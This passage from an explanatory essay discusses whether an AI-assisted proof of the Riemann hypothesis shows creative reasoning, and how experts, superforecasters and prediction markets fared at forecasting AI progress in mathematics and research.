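Reuse is a biased measure of whether a proof contains new ideas. Mathematicians pay more attention to a result that has been in the news, and they may take up an old technique because a famous proof reminded them of it. A count of later papers should therefore separate those that use the theorem from those that use the method, and should leave out work by the company that made the model. Reuse also takes time. Galois's main paper on equations appeared only in 1846, 14 years after his death, and mathematicians took decades more to absorb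 it. A few months without reuse after the Riemann proof would therefore be very weak evidence that it contained no new ideas.

### Solving problems and building theories

Some mathematicians think that counting solved problems misses the purpose of their work. The best known is Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields Medallist, who argued in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that solving problems is a means to broader ends. The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people to explore a landscape but aren't destinations. Mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution. If a machine goes straight to the answer, people may never explore the other approaches or find the ideas they lead to. Tao called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

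He predicted that the mathematical community as a whole would emerge stronger and more resilient, in slides for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) links to. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician, makes a distinction similar to his. In her "checklist" model, mathematics advances when somebody proves the next item on a list of major problems, while in her "generative encounter" model, progress is open-ended and depends partly on what people want to understand.

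Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of First Proof's organisers, divides research into asking a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller ones, and solving those. She told The Indian Express that First Proof concentrated on the third part because it was the easiest to measure, which supports Tao's point about what the evidence covers. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) likewise argues that the core of research is recognising which questions matter and which structures are meaningful. Nearly all the AI results of 2026 began with a question that a person had already asked.

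In March, Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were "pretty sure" a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Riemann hypothesis was solved eight months later. If mathematicians were right about what it needed, Claude and Alpöge must have produced one or the other, which would make solving problems harder to separate from building theories than Tao's lecture suggests.

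But mathematicians could only guess what a proof would require, and existing tools may have been enough for somebody able to combine enough of them. Even if the proof did need something new, that could have been a new connection, Tao's second possibility, which is a form of recombination. So the existence of the proof doesn't show that it contains a new concept. Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium Prize Problem solved, so that result is even weaker evidence of a new concept.

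Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician and author, goes further than Tao and denies that the Riemann proof is mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be an achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. The comparison works if the point of mathematics is the process of working out a proof. It works less well as a claim about ideas, because a helicopter leaves no path for others, while the Lean files record the whole proof for other people to study, though it is extremely hard to follow at present.

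If Masullo's rival draft is correct, comparing it with Claude's proof could help mathematicians tell what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis requires. Ideas that appear in both are probably close to what is needed. If Masullo had to introduce a new kind of object, mathematicians can look for the same object under another name in Claude's proof. If he used only established tools, the old belief that the hypothesis needed a new theory was mistaken, and Claude's success would be much weaker evidence that it had built one.

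## Forecasts of when AI will match human creative reasoning

Forecasters need questions that can be settled by a stated date, so they rarely ask about creative reasoning itself. Mathematicians, for example, may argue for years about whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new concept. Forecasters instead ask about events that seem to require creative reasoning, such as the solution of a famous problem or an AI-written bestseller. The answers therefore depend on how well the event represents creativity, and sometimes on the exact terms for settling the question.

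### Events that stand in for creativity

A named open problem makes a clear forecasting question because experts agreed it was hard before anyone solved it. But a solution doesn't show whether the solver needed a new idea, and a person had already chosen the problem. A single problem may also turn out to be easier than it looked. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes an alternative, a collection of unsolved problems that mathematicians have sorted by significance. With many problems, one that proves easy matters less, but the result depends on the mathematicians' opinions of significance.

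People pay to read a bestselling novel, which is some evidence of its value, but sales also depend on marketing and fame, and a formulaic thriller can outsell a very original book. The first AI bestseller might sell because people are curious about it. *Hurtling through 2026* sets a milestone based on quality instead. Given a one-paragraph prompt, an AI system must make an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play that is as good as the game *Counterfeit Monkey*. This is closer to what most people mean by creativity, but the forecaster is the only judge of whether it has happened.

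A published discovery has to be new and convince experts, but it can still be unclear whether the AI system or a person had the central idea, as the dispute over Claude's enzyme system showed.

Research without human direction covers more of creative reasoning than the other forecast events, because the system has to choose a question, notice when an approach is failing and decide what to try next. It is also the hardest event to define, because somebody always chooses the field and pays for the computers. Forecasters therefore have to specify how much human direction they will allow.

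### Novels, songs and theorems

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. They gave it the same chance of choosing and proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals by about 2059.

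Both dates were much earlier in the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its 2,778 respondents expected the novel within ten years and the theorems by about 2045. They expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2050.

The forecast for songs changed less. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a song good enough for the American Top 40 by about 2027. In 2023, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician, which is a slightly different task.

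The researchers seem to have got the order wrong. They put solving a long-standing problem near the end of their list, yet AI helped to solve one in 2026, while no novel written by AI alone seems to have become a *New York Times* bestseller. One possible reason is that a computer can check a proof but not a novel. Another is that publishers and readers may not want AI novels, however good they are.

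The wording of a question can change a forecast more than several years of AI progress does. In 2023 the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

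### When a proof counts as a solution

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions, mostly about world politics). According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered questions about science in August and September 2025, including how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

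The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports median forecasts for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% for 2040.

These forecasts partly depend on how long official recognition takes, because a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, after its two-year wait. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

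Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to write the survey, therefore gave only 2% for 2027, since a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the panel's median. He was influenced by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which would have meant mid-2026. OpenAI, not DeepMind, announced a Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, a few months after the date Hassabis had suggested.

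A Lean proof alone doesn't meet this question's criteria, even if every checker accepts it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can count for 2030 only if a suitable journal publishes it by the end of 2028 and the Clay Mathematics Institute then recognises it promptly. Clay took about seven years to recognise Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize Problem solved before this.

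Other forecasters used different rules. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and their median was December 2035. On Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, the price of a bet serves as a probability. Traders in *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof by the deadline at 75%. In *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, they put the chance of a solution before 2027 at 29%. In December 2024, the mathematician Daniel Litt made an even bet with Matt Schwartz that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026.

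| Forecast | What has to happen | Did the Riemann proof qualify by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Clay recognises the solution, and specialists agree that AI's part was essential | No |
| Metaculus, independent AI | An AI system works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | No, and Alpöge's guidance may rule it out permanently |
| Manifold, Riemann by 2028 | The proof passes peer review and appears in a prestigious journal | No |
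| Manifold, 129 conjectures | An AI system finds a proof that most mathematicians accept, with the date of posting counting | The date qualifies, but Alpöge's role may not |
| Litt and Schwartz's bet | Somebody proves the hypothesis | Yes, and Litt lost |

Some forecasting questions can resolve "yes" without an AI system doing anything creative. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* would have resolved "yes" if a person had found the proof and an AI system had merely written it out when asked.

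### The 10% forecast

Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. It is unclear when they answered, whether "additional" excluded Navier–Stokes, and whether a Lean proof would count before the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded the prize.

Judging by the superforecasters' probability, the question seems not to have depended on Clay. Clay's two-year wait would have required a solution by the end of 2024, and superforecasters who knew the rule would have given a probability near zero. If the question used a looser rule, the Riemann proof probably satisfied it.

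Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't. So this forecast scores 0.81 under the looser rule and 0.01 under Clay's, although the same proof exists in both cases.

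A score of 0.81 is bad, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give 10% happen about one time in ten. The event that happens scores 0.81 and the other nine score 0.01 each, for an average of 0.09. Someone who said 50% every time would score better on the event that happened but would average 0.25.

One surprise is still some evidence that the superforecasters are badly calibrated about AI. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that they are, and that if so, events they give 10% really happen half the time. The surprise is then five times as likely if they are badly calibrated as if they aren't, which raises our 20% to about 56%. That's a good reason to look at their other forecasts, but not enough to conclude that they are badly calibrated.

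If five of ten events given a 10% chance happened, that would be much stronger evidence, since well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. But this figure assumes the events are unrelated. If AI improves at mathematics in general, it may solve several famous problems around the same time, and forecasters who missed the improvement will be wrong about all of them for the same reason.

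### The wider record

One-year forecasts of AI scores on specific tests have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five tests. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated scores on tests of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual).

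Forecasters have done worse over longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The institute has since said that the median expert also seems to be substantially underestimating progress on more recent tests. Together with the 10% forecast, these low estimates are a better reason to suspect a bias than any one surprise.

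The bias isn't universal, however. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, forecasters gave a 37% chance that AI would have solved two or more problems in Epoch's collection by May 2026. The official count was one or none. People remember the Riemann proof better than forecasts like these, so a fair judgement has to include both.

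Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved got earlier over the course of a year but were still too late. Late in 2025, the Metaculus median was December 2059. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it was in the 2040s in July 2026 and at 2035 just before the proof. He points out that many people on the site don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

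In the summer, a forecaster could reasonably have given a late date. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to being solved than a week before. Claude had just raised the proven minimum share of zeros on Riemann's line, which is a different problem. Three months later, Claude and Alpöge had a full proof of the hypothesis.

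Claude did worse than the human forecasters. It gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and described anything above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated". That forecast has a Brier score of 0.999, not much worse than the 0.81 for a 10% forecast, because the Brier score can't go above 1. The logarithmic score, −log *p*, separates them better, with a penalty of 7.6 for a 0.05% forecast of an event that happens and 2.3 for a 10% forecast. One of Claude's mistakes, which it identified afterwards, was to ignore the possibility that somebody was asking because the proof already existed.

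### Tao's 2050

In mid-October 2026, 35 days before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested "maybe 2050". Reports differ on whether he allowed for an earlier proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says that people and AI might solve it by 2050, while The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* says that Tao expected no solution before then. "Maybe 2050" gives no probability, so the forecast can't be scored.

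Tao also expected the proof to need a new kind of AI and new mathematics. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, which may or may not be "beyond current AI" in Tao's sense, and nobody yet knows how much new mathematics the proof contains. Tao was wrong about the date if he meant no earlier than 2050, but his reasons could still be partly right.

Tao had done better with a broader forecast. In 2025 he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and settle thousands of conjectures, "a few" of them high-profile. OpenAI's October release and the random sample by Jenne and colleagues look like the start of this. The broader forecast may have been more accurate because it didn't depend on the difficulty of one problem.

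### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a model of how AI could automate AI research. The model treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Research taste is the quantity in these forecasts that is closest to creative reasoning.

In outline, the model multiplies the number of experiments researchers can run by how much they learn from an average one. Better coding lets them run more experiments, but only up to a point, because experiments also need computers. Better taste increases how much they learn from each experiment, so it helps even when no more computers are available.

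As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that at today's pace it would take six years to get from AI that can do all the coding to AI that does research as well as the best people. If automatic coding doubles the number of experiments, it would take three years. If AI systems also choose experiments that are twice as informative, it would take 18 months. Taste in choosing experiments therefore has little effect on when AI takes over the coding, but a large effect on how long the next stage takes.

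In April 2026, one of the project's forecasters predicted that coding would be automated in about 2028, and another predicted about 2030. When AI will match the best researchers depends heavily on how fast its taste improves, which is hard to measure. There are many tests of coding, but a test of taste would have to show whether someone chose the right experiment over thousands that nobody ran. The best evidence is indirect. Kirgis's agents handled the engineering but gave up on approaches too early, which suggests that their taste lagged well behind their coding.

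The project's staff have a good record of predicting results on AI tests. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 people who forecast AI progress in 2025. Their worst forecasts overestimated progress in programming and machine learning research. These rankings don't measure how well they can predict AI's research taste.

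OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies have reasons to set ambitious targets, and OpenAI will probably be the first to judge whether it has met this one. A system that improves AI models in ways a program can score might count as meeting the target, even if people still choose what to work on.

Expert surveys give much later dates, but for a much broader set of abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The expert forecasts therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

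OpenAI could therefore meet its target in 2028 without proving the panel wrong. An AI system might do excellent AI research and still be worse than good novelists, teachers or judges at their work.

### Revisions after the Riemann proof

The clearest change in forecasts since November concerns another Millennium Prize Problem, P versus NP, which is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, the estimated chance of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money prediction market.

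Zvi called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. The odds rose from 1 to 19 to about even, a factor of 19. To justify that, traders would have had to think the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved by 2028 as in one where it isn't. But AI could easily be good enough to solve the first problem but not the second. Traders may also have reacted to other news, or changed their minds about how fast AI was improving.

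Since the proof, the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published new forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The larger any revision is, the more it would suggest that the institute's experts see mathematics as a guide to other kinds of work rather than a special case.

### Extrapolating from tests

One way to forecast a date is to extend the trend in test scores. On the Standard harness, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. Expressed as odds, this was a rise of more than 300-fold, from about 1:199 to 1.7:1. If the odds had kept growing at that rate for another three months, the best score in December would have been about 97%, but it was 81.2%. Scores did keep rising quickly, as the trend suggested, but the extrapolation was too high even for the same test.

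Extending the trend in creativity scores gives implausible forecasts. On a test that asks for ten unrelated words, GPT-4 scored 84.6 in 2023 and GPT-4o scored 77.3 in early 2025. A straight line through those points would reach 50, near the bottom of the usual human range, in the early 2030s. Treating the scores as flat is more reasonable, but it implies that AI will never get much better at creative work. AI systems solved famous open problems while these scores barely changed, so flat scores don't rule out important discoveries.

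Forecasters who predict creative reasoning from mathematics or puzzle scores assume that skills learned on tasks a program can check will carry over to tasks that no program can check, while those who predict it from flat creativity scores assume that these skills won't carry over and that developers won't find another way to improve those scores.

### From checkable work to everything else

After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the proof's methods should generalise to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". This broad claim doesn't cover writing a novel or finding a new way of looking at physics. *Understanding AI* considers the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

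The history of astronomy shows why transfer could be hard. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the solar system, but he gave the planets circular orbits, and his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, argues that verifying a correct idea can take decades or longer. A training program that rewarded accurate predictions would have scored Copernicus's model below Ptolemy's. Astronomers had to judge that his idea was worth developing before it produced more accurate predictions.

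Tao also thinks the difficulty now is evaluating ideas, not producing them, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. If he is right, a model that produced better ideas would help less than one that could identify which of a thousand ideas deserved months of work.

Developers could try to make up for the lack of automatic checks by training a second model to judge the work. That model would probably learn from human ratings, which tend to favour the familiar, so it might mark down the most original ideas. Developers could also make more work checkable, for example by building accurate simulators, but someone would have to decide what the simulators should reward.

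AI could also get better at creative work without any direct transfer. Yudkowsky thinks "make AI better at making AI" is among the things AI can test. If so, systems that excel at checkable research might discover how to train models for work that is hard to check. I think this is the most plausible route to an early date, but it also requires research taste, because the systems would have no existing score for judging whether a method trains originality well.

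The trials of research agents give the sceptics some support. Chen's agents did well with an automatic score and Kirgis's did badly without one, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

Forecasters could test this disagreement by asking when agents will first write acceptable papers on at least half of 20 unpublished research questions, with no automatic score and with reviewers who don't know which papers came from AI. The answer wouldn't depend on a famous problem or a prize committee. People who expect skills to transfer should give an early date, while those who don't should expect the agents to keep failing even as their mathematics scores rise.
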